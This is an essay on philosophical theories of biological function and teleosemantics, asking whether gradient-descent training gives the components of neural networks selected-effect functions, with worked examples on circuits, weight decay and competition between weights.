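# Selected-effect functions and teleosemantics in trained neural networks

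## What a function is, and how a network is trained

The function of the heart is to pump blood. The heart also makes a thumping noise that doctors find useful, but making noise is not its function. Philosophers of biology have tried for half a century to explain this difference without supposing that anyone designed the heart. One family of answers, the selected-effect theories, holds that the function of a trait is the effect that explains, through past selection, why the trait is there. Teleosemantics, a family of theories about meaning, holds that an inner state, such as a pattern of activity in an animal's brain, means what it has the function of tracking.

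Artificial neural networks, the programs behind today's chatbots and image generators, are a new kind of case for both theories. Training shapes a network's inner parts through their effects on its performance, without an engineer designing each one. Selection shaped the heart in a similar way. Unlike evolution, though, training has a goal that people choose.

### What a theory of function has to deliver

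Philosophers usually expect a theory of function to distinguish functions from accidents, allow for malfunction, and make sense of how an item's function explains why the item is there. In *What Is a Theory of Function Supposed to Do?*, the philosopher of biology Justin Garson (2016) calls these demands "very traditional".

An effect can be useful without being a function. Noses support glasses, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology* (1996, revised 2026) counts this as accidental utility, not as a function of the nose.

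Malfunction requires that an item can have a function and be unable to perform it. A pineal gland, for example, has the function of secreting melatonin. If disease stops the secretion, the gland still has that function but fails to perform it, which is why a doctor can say that something is wrong. Philosophers often call functions "normative" for this reason, though most of them use the word in a weak sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* points out that a statement of function alone does not imply any claim about what anyone ought to do.

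Of the three demands, explanation is the most puzzling. Biologists say that zebras have stripes because stripes deter biting flies. This seems backwards, since stripes must exist before they can deter anything, but the explanation refers to past selection. Earlier stripes deterred flies, striped zebras left more offspring than stripeless ones, and today's zebras inherited their stripes. Garson, who uses this example in later work, adds that deterring flies is only part of the full causal explanation. *Function and Teleology* draws a parallel with windshield wipers, which manufacturers put on cars because they remove water. For hearts, past selection plays the manufacturer's role. It favoured hearts because they pumped, not because of their sound, so the history that explains why hearts exist also distinguishes their function from their noise.

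Not everyone accepts all three demands. The philosopher Robert Cummins proposed in 1975 that functions explain what a system can do, not why its parts exist. On his account, a part's function is its contribution to some capacity of the system that contains it, whatever the part's history. This is called a causal-role function. Pistons have such functions in cars, and hearts have them in animals. Cummins deliberately gives up malfunction, so a heart with a hole in its septum that cannot circulate enough blood lacks the function of circulating it. A part can also have a function in producing disease or death, which some philosophers count as a virtue of the account and others as a sign that the account departs too far from biological practice. The account is attractive for studying machines because one can find causal-role functions by taking a machine apart, without knowing its history.

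### Weights, units, heads and circuits

A neural network consists of many simple units, or neurons, arranged in layers. Each unit takes in several numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and applies a fixed rule to the sum, such as turning negative sums into zero. The unit passes the result, called its activation, to units in the next layer. Each weight is the adjustable strength of one connection. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an image model in which the first layers respond to edges and basic shapes, while deeper layers combine these into more complex patterns such as faces.

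Most current language models are transformers, a design built around attention. Text enters a transformer as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Attention heads move information from one token's position to another's. Each head computes a "query" at the current position and a "key" at each earlier one. Where the query and key match well, the head carries a "value" forward from the earlier position.

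A circuit is a group of such parts that together carry out some task. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, describe one small enough to follow from end to end. They trained small transformers on Python code and forced most of the weights to zero; in the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand is nonzero. They then looked for the parts that close quoted text with a single or double mark to match the opening one. Two units and one attention head carry out most of this task. The first unit has a positive activation at an opening quotation mark of either kind. The second is positive at a double mark and negative at a single one. The attention head, which comes later, uses the first unit's output as its key, so it attends to the opening mark. It uses the second unit's output as its value, which carries the kind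 of mark to the position where the model must predict the closing one.

To check their circuits, Gao and colleagues froze everything outside them at its average activation, and the models could still perform the tasks. When they disabled only the circuits, performance fell severely. This is good evidence of a causal-role function, but it doesn't show whether the quotation circuit exists *because* it closes strings, which a selected-effect theorist would need to know.

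Few parts of ordinary networks are this tidy. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025), a paper on the field that tries to reverse-engineer networks, warns that units, weights and attention heads often fail to correspond to meaningful roles. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse networks make sense individually, which is not true of dense networks. But it also notes that one weight can take part in many circuits and contribute differently to each, so a single weight may have no one effect that could serve as its function. This report therefore uses the neutral word "component" for any part of a network to which someone might ascribe a function: a weight, a unit, an attention head, a circuit, or a direction in activation space, meaning a particular pattern of activity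 across many units.

### How training changes the weights

A new network starts with random weights and produces nonsense. Developers measure how bad its output is with a single number, the loss, which training is set up to reduce. For language models, the loss is usually cross-entropy. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next in the text. If the model gave that token a probability of 0.5, the loss is about 0.69; at 0.9, it is about 0.11. Training uses the average loss over many tokens.

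The standard method of reducing the loss is gradient descent. For each weight, the computer works out a slope: how steeply the loss would rise or fall if that weight alone went up a little. Then it applies one rule to all the weights together:

new weight = old weight − learning rate × slope

The developers choose the learning rate, a small number that controls the size of the step. The weight goes down if raising it would raise the loss (a positive slope), and up if raising it would lower the loss.

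A toy network with one weight multiplies its input by that weight. Suppose the input is 2, the right answer is 3, and the loss is the square of the error. With the weight at 0.5, the output is 1, the error is −2 and the loss is 4. The slope of the loss with respect to the weight is −8. With a learning rate of 0.05, the new weight is 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9, the output rises to 1.8 and the loss falls to 1.44. Another step brings the weight to 1.14 and the loss to about 0.52. A real network has millions or billions of weights and trains on a fresh batch of examples at every step, and developers use refinements of the basic rule, but the principle is the same. Gao and colleagues used one such refinement and, after each step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero.

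Language models go through this process in stages. In pre-training, developers have the model predict huge amounts of text, which produces a base model with broad information but no particular task. According to Bengio and colleagues, this stage takes weeks or months and exposes a model to billions or trillions of examples.

Fine-tuning trains the base model further. In supervised fine-tuning, developers choose a narrower set of examples, such as a large collection of radiological images for a model meant for radiology, and training adjusts the weights to lower the loss on those examples.

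Developers now use reinforcement learning heavily after pre-training. It replaces the loss with a reward, a number that training is set up to raise. The model produces outputs, a scoring procedure rewards or penalises them, and the weights shift to make highly rewarded outputs more likely. The scores may come from human preferences or, in mathematics and programming, from an automatic check of whether the answer is correct. A component can therefore be trained under several objectives in turn. For example, a circuit may form while the model is learning to predict text and then persist because it helps produce answers that people like.

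### Purposes and mappings

Machine learning also often uses the word "function" in its mathematical sense, for a mapping, which assigns one output to each input. Squaring a number is a function in this sense, and so is the rule a unit applies to its sum. The loss is a function that assigns a number to each setting of the weights, given the data. A whole network is also a function once its weights are fixed. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* uses the word this way when it observes that a model's success at some input-output function does not show how the model carries it out. *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (2024), on explaining the behaviour of AI systems, uses both meanings within a few lines. It mentions a "transition function learned during training" and soon afterwards asks how to assess whether a network fulfils its "teleological function", that is, its purpose.

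A mapping meets none of the three demands. It covers every output alike, so it does not divide effects into functions and accidents. It does not explain why anything exists. And it cannot malfunction, because wrong outputs belong to it too. Another of Gao and colleagues' circuits illustrates this last point. The circuit determines whether a Python list needs one closing bracket or two. One attention head averages a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding tokens, and the size of the average indicates how deeply the lists are nested. A second head applies a threshold, so that the model produces two brackets only when the average is high enough. But the average shrinks as the number of tokens grows. Gao and colleagues predicted from the wiring that the circuit would fail on long lists, and when they tested some, the model got them wrong. Dense models of similar ability made the same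 mistake.

Considered as a mapping, the network did nothing wrong on the long lists. Its weights determine an output for any list, long or short, and it produced that output. Calling the error a malfunction assumes that the circuit is *for* tracking nesting depth, and we then need to explain what gives it that function. The explanation might lie in the training history. But if the circuit lowered the loss by giving the right bracket on lists of ordinary length, an error on a much longer list may fall outside its function and so be a limitation rather than a malfunction.

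Biologists have their own minimal sense of "function", which is easy to confuse with purpose. Garson, following the philosopher Karen Neander, describes a part's function in this sense as any activity that its structure permits. The kneecap permits the knee to extend. A crushed kneecap no longer does, but in the minimal sense it has only changed, not malfunctioned. An interpretability researcher who says that an attention head "functions as" a bracket detector may be claiming only that the head's structure permits it to detect brackets.

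### An objective that someone wrote down

Natural selection requires that individuals vary, that offspring inherit some of the variation, and that some variants survive or reproduce better than others because of how they differ. It does not require an objective. Stripes spread because striped zebras left more descendants, though nobody specified that zebras should deter flies or even have descendants.

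A training run appears different. It typically involves one network, which changes in place and has no offspring, and a loss that someone wrote down before the run began. There is disagreement about whether this process counts as a kind of selection and about how to describe its products. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) opens by stating that neural networks "aren't built; they're grown", and likens the study of them to natural science. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) instead contrasts nervous systems that evolved over millions of years with artificial networks "designed by human engineers".

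Each description fits a different level. People choose the architecture, the data, the loss and the learning rate, but they do not normally choose the circuits. Gao and colleagues specified a cross-entropy loss and a limit on the number of nonzero weights, neither of which refers to quotation marks or brackets. After training the models, they needed roughly a day of a researcher's work on each circuit to find out how it operated, whereas the manufacturer of a windshield wiper already knows how the wiper works.

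The human contribution matters most for teleosemantics, which explains meaning through functions. A computer's trackpad has the function of moving the cursor because its designers or users intend it to. Teleosemantics cannot use functions of that sort as its foundation, because intentions are already about things, and the theory is meant to explain how anything can be about something else. If the functions of a network's components resemble the heart's, they might ground meanings that belong to the network itself, but if they resemble the trackpad's, any meaning they support comes from the people who trained it.

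Do the components of a network get functions from training, as organs get them from natural selection? And are those functions different in kind because humans choose the loss?

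## The selected-effect theory of function

The modern debate starts from a two-line formula that the American philosopher Larry Wright published in 1973. The function of X is Z if and only if

(a) X is there because it does Z, and

(b) Z is a consequence of X's being there.

A heart's pumping meets both conditions, but its noise meets only (b). Wright meant the formula to cover both artifacts and organisms. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, he even wanted it to fit creationist biology, in which hearts are there because God wanted blood to circulate. He therefore left the tense of "does" open, so X may be there because it does, did or will do Z.

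Wright's formula doesn't mention selection, but most of his successors held that past selection makes (a) true of organs. Their theories are called selected-effect theories, and "etiological function" is a synonym for "selected-effect function". Twenty years later, Peter Godfrey-Smith judged in *Functions: Consensus Without Unity* (1993) that much of the literature had been refining Wright's idea, although several of the writers resisted that description.

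### The leaking hose

One reason for bringing in selection is a counterexample to Wright's formula from Christopher Boorse's *Wright on Functions* (1976). A scientist builds a laser that draws chlorine gas through a rubber hose. He notices that the hose has broken, but the gas knocks him unconscious before he can mend it. The release of gas is a consequence of the break, and the break is still there because it releases gas, since otherwise the scientist would have mended it. Wright's formula therefore implies that the break has the function of releasing gas, which is absurd.

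Wright later conceded a similar counterexample. When a man grips an electrified pole, the current through him prevents him from letting go, so his grip persists because of the current it lets through. Wright responded by requiring that the consequence be a "virtue", which for organs means an adaptive effect. Others instead required a process of selection, which the break in the hose did not undergo because it has no ancestors and never competed with other breaks. This reply works only if selection requires more than a thing persisting because of its own effects. Otherwise, the break would again count as having a function.

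The formula also makes malfunction hard to understand, because (b) requires X to do Z, and a diseased heart may not pump at all. Wright denied that "because X does Z" reduces to a claim about what things like X did in the past, which rules out reading the formula as referring to earlier hearts. Ruth Millikan, whose own theory defines function historically, objects in *In Defense of Proper Functions* (1989) that he never explains how a fact about the present could cause something to be there now.

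### Millikan: copies, families and producers

Millikan set out the theory in her 1984 book *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories*. She meant it to cover organs, instincts, words, customs and tools, and she defined proper function in several steps.

The theory starts with copying. One item is a copy, or "reproduction", of another in some respect if they are alike in that respect and the process that made the copy guaranteed the likeness, so that if the original had been different, within some range, the copy would have been different in the same way. A photocopy meets this condition. Two prints of the same boot are alike, but neither is a copy of the other, because changing one would not have changed the other.

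A reproductively established family is a set of items that share a character because they descend by copying from the same model. Genes and words form such families. Hearts don't do so directly, because a child's heart is not a copy of its mother's. If a surgeon reshapes a woman's heart, the hearts of children she has later do not take on the new shape. Parents pass on copies of genes, and some of these genes have the function of producing hearts. Millikan therefore puts hearts in a "higher-order" family, whose members are alike because members of another family have the function of producing such things.

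An item has a *direct* proper function F if its family's history meets these conditions:

- Some of its ancestors did F.
- They did it partly because they had the character that defines the family.
- Having this character went together with doing F across a group that also included items without the character.
- This correlation helps to explain why the family multiplied, and so why the present item exists.

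Comparing items that had the character with items that lacked it shows what difference the character made. A property that merely accompanied the useful one would not explain why the family multiplied. Philosophers therefore say that hearts were selected *for* pumping, not for making noise.

On Millikan's account, a malformed heart that has never pumped can still have the function of pumping. It belongs to the family of hearts if genes with the function of producing hearts produced it, and if the process came close enough to the usual one for the result to resemble normal hearts in some respects. Its function then comes from what earlier hearts did, whatever it can do itself. Millikan doesn't say exactly how close the process has to come, and she accepts borderline cases, which she traces to partial failures of whatever produced the item. If something does count as a heart, being unable to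 pump makes it defective rather than borderline.

Millikan argues that resemblance alone cannot determine which functional kind a thing belongs to. A piece of driftwood may look just like an oar without being one, and a can opener built on a new principle may resemble no earlier can opener and fail to open cans, yet still be a can opener. What typical members of a kind do cannot settle the matter either, since a typical mating display may well fail to attract a mate. A drawback of relying on history is that a molecule-for-molecule double of a person, formed by accident, would have no functions at all, a case known as Swampman.

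On the account so far, a function requires ancestors that performed it. Millikan uses a chameleon's skin to illustrate a case without such ancestors. A mechanism in the skin rearranges pigment, and its function is to produce a pattern that matches whatever the chameleon is sitting on. Real chameleons change colour largely for other reasons, such as signalling to one another, but the argument doesn't depend on this. Millikan calls the function *relational* because it specifies a relation between the skin and its surroundings without specifying a particular pattern.

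If the chameleon sits on a carpet with a design no chameleon has ever touched, the mechanism has the function of producing that design. Millikan calls this an *adapted* proper function because the mechanism's history and the present surroundings together determine it. The resulting skin pattern is new, so it cannot have a direct proper function. It has *derived* proper functions, which come from the mechanism that produced it. One is to hide the animal from predators, which is a function of every pattern the mechanism produces. Another is to match this particular carpet, and this function is both derived and adapted.

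In Millikan's short 1989 version of the theory, an item has a derived proper function F if the device that produced it has the function F and normally performs F by producing items of that sort. Items can fail to perform their derived functions too. If a chameleon's color-changing mechanism goes wrong and turns its skin plain green, the green has the function of hiding the chameleon but doesn't perform it. Millikan needs derived functions to account for thoughts and sentences, because people constantly produce ones that nobody has produced before.

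### Neander and the objection from Harvey

Karen Neander's version is narrower. Her definition in *Functions as Selected Effects* (1991) concerns biological function and refers only to natural selection. An organ's function is to do whatever organs of its type did that contributed to the inclusive fitness of the organism's ancestors and caused natural selection to favour the genotype responsible for the organ. (Inclusive fitness includes an individual's own offspring and its effects on the reproduction of its relatives.) The definition would have to be extended to cover words, customs and learned habits.

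Both theories face a historical objection. William Harvey published his account of the heart and the circulation of the blood in 1628, and Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* did not appear until 1859. The objection is that Harvey knew the heart's function without knowing about natural selection, so "function" cannot mean "selected effect". Millikan says that Boorse, Ernest Nagel and Wright himself all raised this objection.

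Millikan answers that her definition is a theoretical one, like the statement that water is H2O, and not an analysis of what anyone means by the word. People recognised water before they knew any chemistry, and Harvey could likewise recognise a function without knowing what having a function consists in. She dismisses the search for necessary and sufficient conditions for applying a word, calling it a "philosophical chimera".

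Neander thought this conceded too much. She kept conceptual analysis but applied it to the concept that present-day biologists use, which their theories have shaped. Harvey had different theories and may have had a different concept of function, so what he meant in 1628 is not evidence of what a physiologist means now.

Neander's defence therefore depends on a disputable claim about how biologists talk. In a later paper, the philosopher Paul Griffiths argued that much functional language in biology refers to the causal roles that parts play, and that biology would be impossible otherwise. If he is right, the selected-effect theory captures at most one of the ways biologists use the word "function". Millikan's defence depends less on usage. She says the final justification for her definition is its usefulness in building other theories, including her theory of meaning.

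### Vestiges and recent history

A selected-effect theory must specify which past selection determines a trait's current function. According to Kim Sterelny and Paul Griffiths's *Sex and Death* (1999), the human appendix evolved because it housed bacteria that helped our distant ancestors digest cellulose, but it no longer increases our fitness. Similarly, penguins and emus descend from birds whose forelimbs were selected for flight. If any past selection were enough to give a trait a function, a penguin's flippers would have the function of flying, and every penguin would be malfunctioning. But biologists call an emu's wings vestigial, meaning that they have lost their old function.

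"Modern-history" versions of the theory, which Griffiths and Godfrey-Smith developed in the early 1990s, therefore count only recent selection. In *Functional Analysis and Proper Functions* (1993), Griffiths ascribes a function F to a trait if a selective explanation of why some organisms still have the trait must cite F as part of what made it advantageous. For a given trait, he takes the recent period to be long enough for mutations to have produced variants for selection to act on, so that the trait would have begun to regress if it had contributed nothing to fitness. Godfrey-Smith (1994) defines a function as an effect that explains the recent maintenance of a trait under selection.

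Selection can maintain a trait even while the trait becomes less common. Griffiths quotes a wording of Neander's definition that requires the effect to have made the genotype more common, and he uses a standard model from evolutionary theory to show that this is too strict. In a population of "Doves", animals settle disputes by posturing and run away from any serious attack. Then "Hawks" arrive, which fight. Hawks do well while they are rare, but as they multiply they injure one another more often, and the two types can settle into a stable mixture. Doves are now a smaller share of the population, but they persist because they avoid injury. Griffiths argues that avoiding injury is therefore a function of their behaviour, acquired while the behaviour was becoming rarer.

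A trait can also change its function without changing its form. In an example Griffiths takes from Darwin, baring the teeth began in certain primates as a preparation for attack, later came to express anger as well, and in humans only expresses anger. On the modern-history theory, a trait's present function is the one that recent selection supports.

The modern-history theory has trouble when a trait has no variants to select between. Peter Schwartz, in *Proper Function and Recent Selection* (1999), points out that a trait may have persisted lately because no variants arose, or because selection favoured it for some other effect. If every member of a species has long had a working version of some organ, recent selection may not have acted on it, and under the modern-history theory the organ would then have no function. Schwartz proposes that a trait which selection once favoured for an effect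 keeps its function as long as that effect continues to be useful. This accounts better for organs that everyone has, but it weakens the link between function and selection, because selection explains only how the trait became common, and usefulness alone is enough to maintain its function.

Another worry is that these theories are circular. To find a heart's function, one looks at what earlier hearts were selected for, but if having a certain function is part of what makes something a heart, one must know the function before one can identify those earlier hearts. Neander and Alex Rosenberg replied that one can start with the line of descent, which inheritance fixes without reference to function, and divide it wherever selection for a given effect starts or stops. An item has the function that belongs to its own segment of the line. The same procedure handles vestiges such as an emu's wings,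 which lie beyond the point where selection for flight stopped.

### Cummins: what a part contributes

Cummins proposed his causal-role account because he thought theories of this kind misunderstood what functions explain. *Functional Analysis* (1975) attacks the assumption that scientists ascribe a function to something to explain why it is there. Cummins uses the example of a sundial's pointer. Its function of telling the time explains why it is there if somebody put it there for that reason. But suppose the pointer is a stone that fell into place when a building collapsed, and local people have told the time by it ever since. It may well have the same function, but this doesn't explain how it got there. Cummins argued that nobody put hearts in place for a reason either, so their function cannot explain their presence in that way.

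Cummins anticipated the natural reply that selection plays the same role for hearts as the builder did for the sundial. He argued that an organism has a heart because its genes specify one, and those genes arose by mutation. Selection removes bad genetic plans but does not rewrite any, so it can explain why there are animals with hearts, but not why those animals have them. Neander later replied to a similar argument by Elliott Sober. She argued that selection is cumulative. It determines which genotypes are common, and therefore which ones the next mutations alter, so it affects what arises as well as what survives. This is convincing for an organ that took thousands of small steps to evolve, but much less so for a trait that appeared in a single mutation.

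Cummins defines a causal-role function relative to some capacity of a system. A part has the function of doing F if it can do F and this ability is part of a good explanation of how the system has that capacity. Griffiths gives the example of an animal's ability to survive and reproduce, which breaks down into moving, feeding, escaping and mating. Feeding in turn breaks down into taking in food, chewing it, digesting it and absorbing the nutrients. The analysis ends with simple capacities that physical laws explain directly, such as a membrane's capacity to let a substance through.

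Critics object that Cummins's account yields far too many functions. Relative to the body's capacity to die of an infestation, the liver has the function of housing parasitic flukes. A lump of dirt stuck in a pipe can act as a one-way valve. In Millikan's example, clouds have the function of making rain in the water cycle, although clouds are not for anything. Cummins can reply that some of these analyses are more worth giving than others. An analysis explains more when the parts' abilities are much simpler than the system's and different in kind, and when the parts are organised in a complex way. This answers the dirt example but not the fluke example, because a disease can be as complex as digestion.

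The other complaint, which Marc Artiga repeats in *A Dual-Aspect Theory of Artifact Function*, is that the account doesn't allow for malfunction. Appealing to the fact that hearts usually pump requires some other principle for grouping broken hearts with working ones, and Millikan's families provide it. She thinks Cummins described what it is to *function as* a pump, whereas she described what it is to *have the function* of pumping. A broken heart has that function even though it doesn't function as a pump.

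The two accounts can also work together. Griffiths defines a trait's selected-effect functions as the causal-role functions that Cummins's method would assign it in an analysis of how the organism's ancestors survived and reproduced. If he is right, one has to know what a part contributed before asking whether that contribution explains why the part is there. A causal-role analysis of today's organism is useful but insufficient evidence of what the part contributed, because the ancestors may have used it differently.

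On forward-looking "propensity" theories, a trait has a function if it disposes its bearer to survive and reproduce in its natural surroundings, whether or not selection has ever acted on it. A beneficial mutation therefore has a function in the first animal to carry it. But dispositions depend on conditions, and Millikan argues that one cannot say which conditions are normal without appealing to history. If normal conditions were the average conditions for mice, throwing every mouse but one into outer space would change the normal conditions for the one left behind. If they were the best conditions for mice, they would include the absence of cats. She concludes that normal conditions must be like those in which the dispositions of earlier mice helped them survive.

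### What each account requires of a history

Selected-effect accounts differ over whether an item must be copied from ancestors to have a function, whether those ancestors must have competed with variants in a population, and whether the selection must be recent.

| Account | Copying | A population with variants | Recent maintenance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wright's formula | Not required | Not required | Not required; persisting because of an effect is enough |
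| Direct proper function | Required, of the item itself or of whatever produces its kind | Required: items with and without the character | Not required |
| Derived proper function | Not required of the item, but required further back | Not required of the item, but required further back | Not required |
| Neander's definition | Required, through genes | Required | Intended, though not stated in the definition |
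| Modern history | Required, through inheritance | Required, and recently | Required |
| Continuing usefulness | Required, through inheritance | Required at some time in the past | Continued usefulness is enough |
| Causal role | Not required | Not required | Not required |
| Propensity | Not required | Not required | Not required; present dispositions count |

An item has a derived proper function only if its producer has a proper function of its own. That producer may owe its function to another producer, but the series must end in something with a direct proper function, and therefore with copied ancestors. Garson has proposed a selected-effect theory that does not require copying. In his theory, differential retention is enough, meaning that some items in a population last longer than others because of what they do.

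## Whether gradient descent is a kind of selection

Natural selection sorts variants that already exist. Striped zebras can become more common without any zebra changing its coat. Gradient descent instead calculates a change to a single network and applies it, so it has no variants to sort. Similarly, a carpenter who planes a door until it fits is adjusting one door, not choosing among several. If functions come from selection, a network trained this way would seem to have none.

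Immunologists once disagreed about a similar distinction when explaining why antibodies fit the foreign molecules, or antigens, that they attack, as Garson (2012) recounts in *Function, Selection, and Construction in the Brain*. On "instructionist" theories, the antigen moulds a pliable antibody to its own shape. Niels Jerne proposed in 1955 that the body instead makes many different antibodies at random, and that an antigen causes the ones that match it to multiply. Either process would produce a good fit, so a good fit alone is not evidence of selection. Gradient descent looks like the instructionist process, because the training examples determine which way each weight moves.

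### From 0.5 to 0.6

Suppose two variants each make up half of a population. Individuals of one variant leave 1.2 offspring on average, and those of the other leave 0.8. In the next generation, the variants' shares are 0.5 × 1.2 = 0.6 and 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4.

A single weight w starts at 0.5, with the loss (w − 1)² and a learning rate of 0.1. The slope is 2 × (0.5 − 1) = −1, so the new weight is 0.5 − 0.1 × (−1) = 0.6. The weight has risen by the same amount as the first variant's share, but it measures the strength of one connection, and there was no rival weight to become rarer.

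One reply is that the slope is a comparison between rivals. The loss would be 0.2401 at a weight of 0.51 and 0.2601 at 0.49. Dividing the difference by the gap of 0.02 between the weights gives −1 again. A developer could therefore make two copies of the network with these weights, run both, and use their losses to work out the same step. Some researchers train networks by testing many randomly altered copies, a method called evolution strategies. It would be odd if a component's having a function depended on whether the computer found the same answer by running copies or by calculus.

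But running the copies does not quite turn the process into selection. Neither copy is an ancestor of the next network, whose weight of 0.6 is calculated from both results. Selection favours a trait because of something earlier instances of it did, whereas gradient descent can strengthen a connection that has never done anything, because the step depends on what the connection would do if its weight changed. Suppose a weight is zero, the input is 2 and the right answer is 3. The weight contributes nothing to the output, yet the slope is −12, and a learning rate of 0.05 raises the weight to 0.6.

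The objection is therefore right about the origins of many components, but it leaves open why they persist. Once a connection has an effect, later training steps can strengthen, preserve or remove it because of that effect. On modern-history theories, function depends more on recent maintenance than on origins. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) argue in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* that the training of language models meets teleosemantics' requirement for a selective, evolution-like process. Whether it does depends on how closely a theory of function requires that process to resemble natural selection.

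### Competing synapses

Garson (2016), in *A Generalized Selected Effects Theory of Function*, defines a trait's function as the activity that contributed to its differential reproduction, or its differential retention, within a population. This definition requires less than most, since a trait can have a function without being copied. He argues that anyone who accepts the traditional theory should accept this one, because differential retention meets the three traditional demands on a theory of function just as well, and he sees no principled reason to require copying.

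Synapses, the connections between neurons, are his main example. They don't reproduce, but some last longer than others. In the 1960s, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel kept one eye of newborn kittens closed for several months. In normal cats, about 80% of the cells in the visual cortex respond to both eyes, but in these kittens the vast majority responded only to the open eye. Connections from the closed eye disappear when those from the other eye are active. Disuse alone cannot explain the loss, because kittens that grow up in the dark keep most of the cells that respond to both eyes.

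Hubel and Wiesel inferred that the connections compete. They may compete for a growth factor that the receiving neuron makes. When experimenters supplied extra growth factor, the cortex did not divide into regions dominated by one eye or the other. When they withheld it, connections from both eyes decayed. On Garson's account, a surviving synapse's function is whatever it did that caused it to outcompete its rival, which here is carrying visual information.

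Garson contrasts this with neural construction, in which activity builds or strengthens connections without competition between them. The psychologist Donald Hebb described the standard case in 1949, in which the connection between two neurons grows stronger when one repeatedly helps to fire the other. Suppose neuron A connects to C, and B connects to D. A and C fire together, so their connection strengthens, while B and D do not, so theirs weakens. If neither connection affects what happens to the other, they are not competing. Garson holds that construction of this kind creates no new functions and at most amplifies existing ones.

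Other philosophers had proposed weaker conditions for learning to count as selection. David Papineau suggested that learning "reinforced" and "developed" some brain mechanisms because of what they produced, and Godfrey-Smith wrote in 1992 that a learned character has a selective basis whenever the mind maintains it because of its consequences. Garson objects that almost any connection that strengthens with use would then qualify. Even the firing pattern of an epileptic seizure might have a function, which is the same problem that the leaking hose raised.

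By the lenient standard, gradient descent gives a function to any component that training maintains because the component lowers the loss. By Garson's stricter standard, if training strengthened each component separately, it would be construction rather than selection, even if the components worked well.

Weights in one network do affect one another, because each weight's gradient depends on the output they all help produce. Suppose two components add their signals together and the right total is 1. Once one component supplies 0.9, only 0.1 of error remains for the other to remove, so its weights get smaller updates. This is at least the start of a competition, though neither component has yet eliminated the other.

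### Rocks on a beach

Lasting longer than others is not enough to give something a function. Kingsbury (2008), in *Learning and Selection*, imagines rocks of different hardness on a beach. Waves grind down the soft ones first, and eventually only hard ones remain. Their hardness explains why they are still there, but it isn't *for* resisting the waves, and a rock that crumbles has not malfunctioned. Kingsbury uses the example to distinguish sorting from selection, which needs repeated rounds of copying, so that later items have their features because those features helped earlier items leave descendants.

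Garson replied that the rocks do not form a population, because members of a population affect each other's chances of surviving or reproducing, whereas each rock on the beach erodes on its own. Neander suggested piling the rocks up, so that the hard ones wear down the soft. Garson answered that each member of a true population interacts with many others, while a rock in a pile touches only its neighbours. Critics then proposed a rockfall and a rock-polishing tumbler, in which every rock can hit every other.

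Peter Schulte thinks the problem is that the rocks still don't compete. When a fast mouse reaches a food pellet first, the same act benefits it and harms its slower rival. A hard rock gains nothing by grinding a soft one, and even wears itself down. Garson thinks this is nearly right but too broad. An animal that fouls a pool while drinking from it also harms others by doing what benefits itself, but it isn't competing with them. His revised definition requires the members of a population to be of the same type and to affect each other's prospects through common resources, so that each member's use of a resource helps or hinders the others' use of it. Rocks in a tumbler don't meet this definition because they use no such resource.

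Not everyone thinks the theory can be repaired. Roloff (2023), in *Populations of Neurons and Rocks?*, defends Millikan's requirement of copying and argues that Garson's side had yet to supply a workable notion of a population. But requiring copying doesn't exclude every odd case either. Mark Bedau argued that clay crystals can undergo natural selection, since they grow, break and pass on their structure, yet nobody thinks a crystal that fails to break has malfunctioned. Requiring a common resource is supposed to exclude both the crystals and the rocks.

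Garson offers this as a theory of biological function and leaves artifacts aside. Applying it to networks extends the theory, but his test is clear enough to try. The test is whether there are components of the same type that do better or worse than one another by using something they share.

### Weight decay and limited room

Many training runs include weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. With a learning rate of 0.001 and a decay setting of 0.1, each step multiplies the weight by 1 − 0.0001 = 0.9999, in addition to the usual update that lowers the loss. A weight that doesn't affect the loss undergoes only the decay, so it falls to about 37% of its starting value after 10,000 steps and to less than 0.01% after 100,000. For a weight to stay at 0.5, the slope of the loss with respect to that weight must average −0.05 to offset the decay.

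Weight decay therefore makes a weight's persistence depend on its continuing usefulness, much as emus' wings shrank once flight was no longer useful. Developers usually lower the learning rate late in a run, which slows the decay, so a weight that has only recently become useless may remain in the finished network. But under decay alone, as with the rocks on the beach in the earlier example, each weight would shrink at the same rate whether or not the others were there.

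Combined with a shared error, decay can produce real displacement. Imagine a network with two routes from input to output. Each route is a chain of two weights, both equal to u, and carries a signal of strength g, so it adds g × u² to the output. One route has a signal of strength 1 and the other a weaker signal of 0.8. The right output is 1, the loss is the square of the error e (the right output minus the actual one), and the decay setting is 0.1. Each step then multiplies the weights in a route by

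1 + learning rate × (2 × g × e − 0.1)

A route grows when 2 × g × e is above 0.1 and shrinks when it is below. The stronger route neither grows nor shrinks at an error of 0.05, and the same is true of the weaker one at 0.0625. Alone, the weaker route would reduce the error to 0.0625 and persist. With the stronger route present, the error eventually settles at 0.05, which is too small to sustain the weaker route, so the weaker route fades away.

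This resembles the kittens' closed eye more than the beach. The weaker route was still useful, and it disappeared because the other route reduced the error it depended on. Ecologists describe the same pattern when two species live on one food and the species that can survive on less of it drives out the other. The routes are of the same type and each reduces what is available to the other, as Garson's definition requires, even if one doubts that an error is a "resource" because nobody would call a smaller error a shortage. Without the decay, both routes would stop growing once the error reached zero, and both would remain.

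The sparse training that Gao and colleagues used is a more literal competition. Only a fixed number of weights survived each step, so a weight had to be larger than the others to remain. This rule selects directly for size. Size reflects usefulness because the loss drives the weights' growth, but the match is imperfect, and a weight may survive for a while because it started large.

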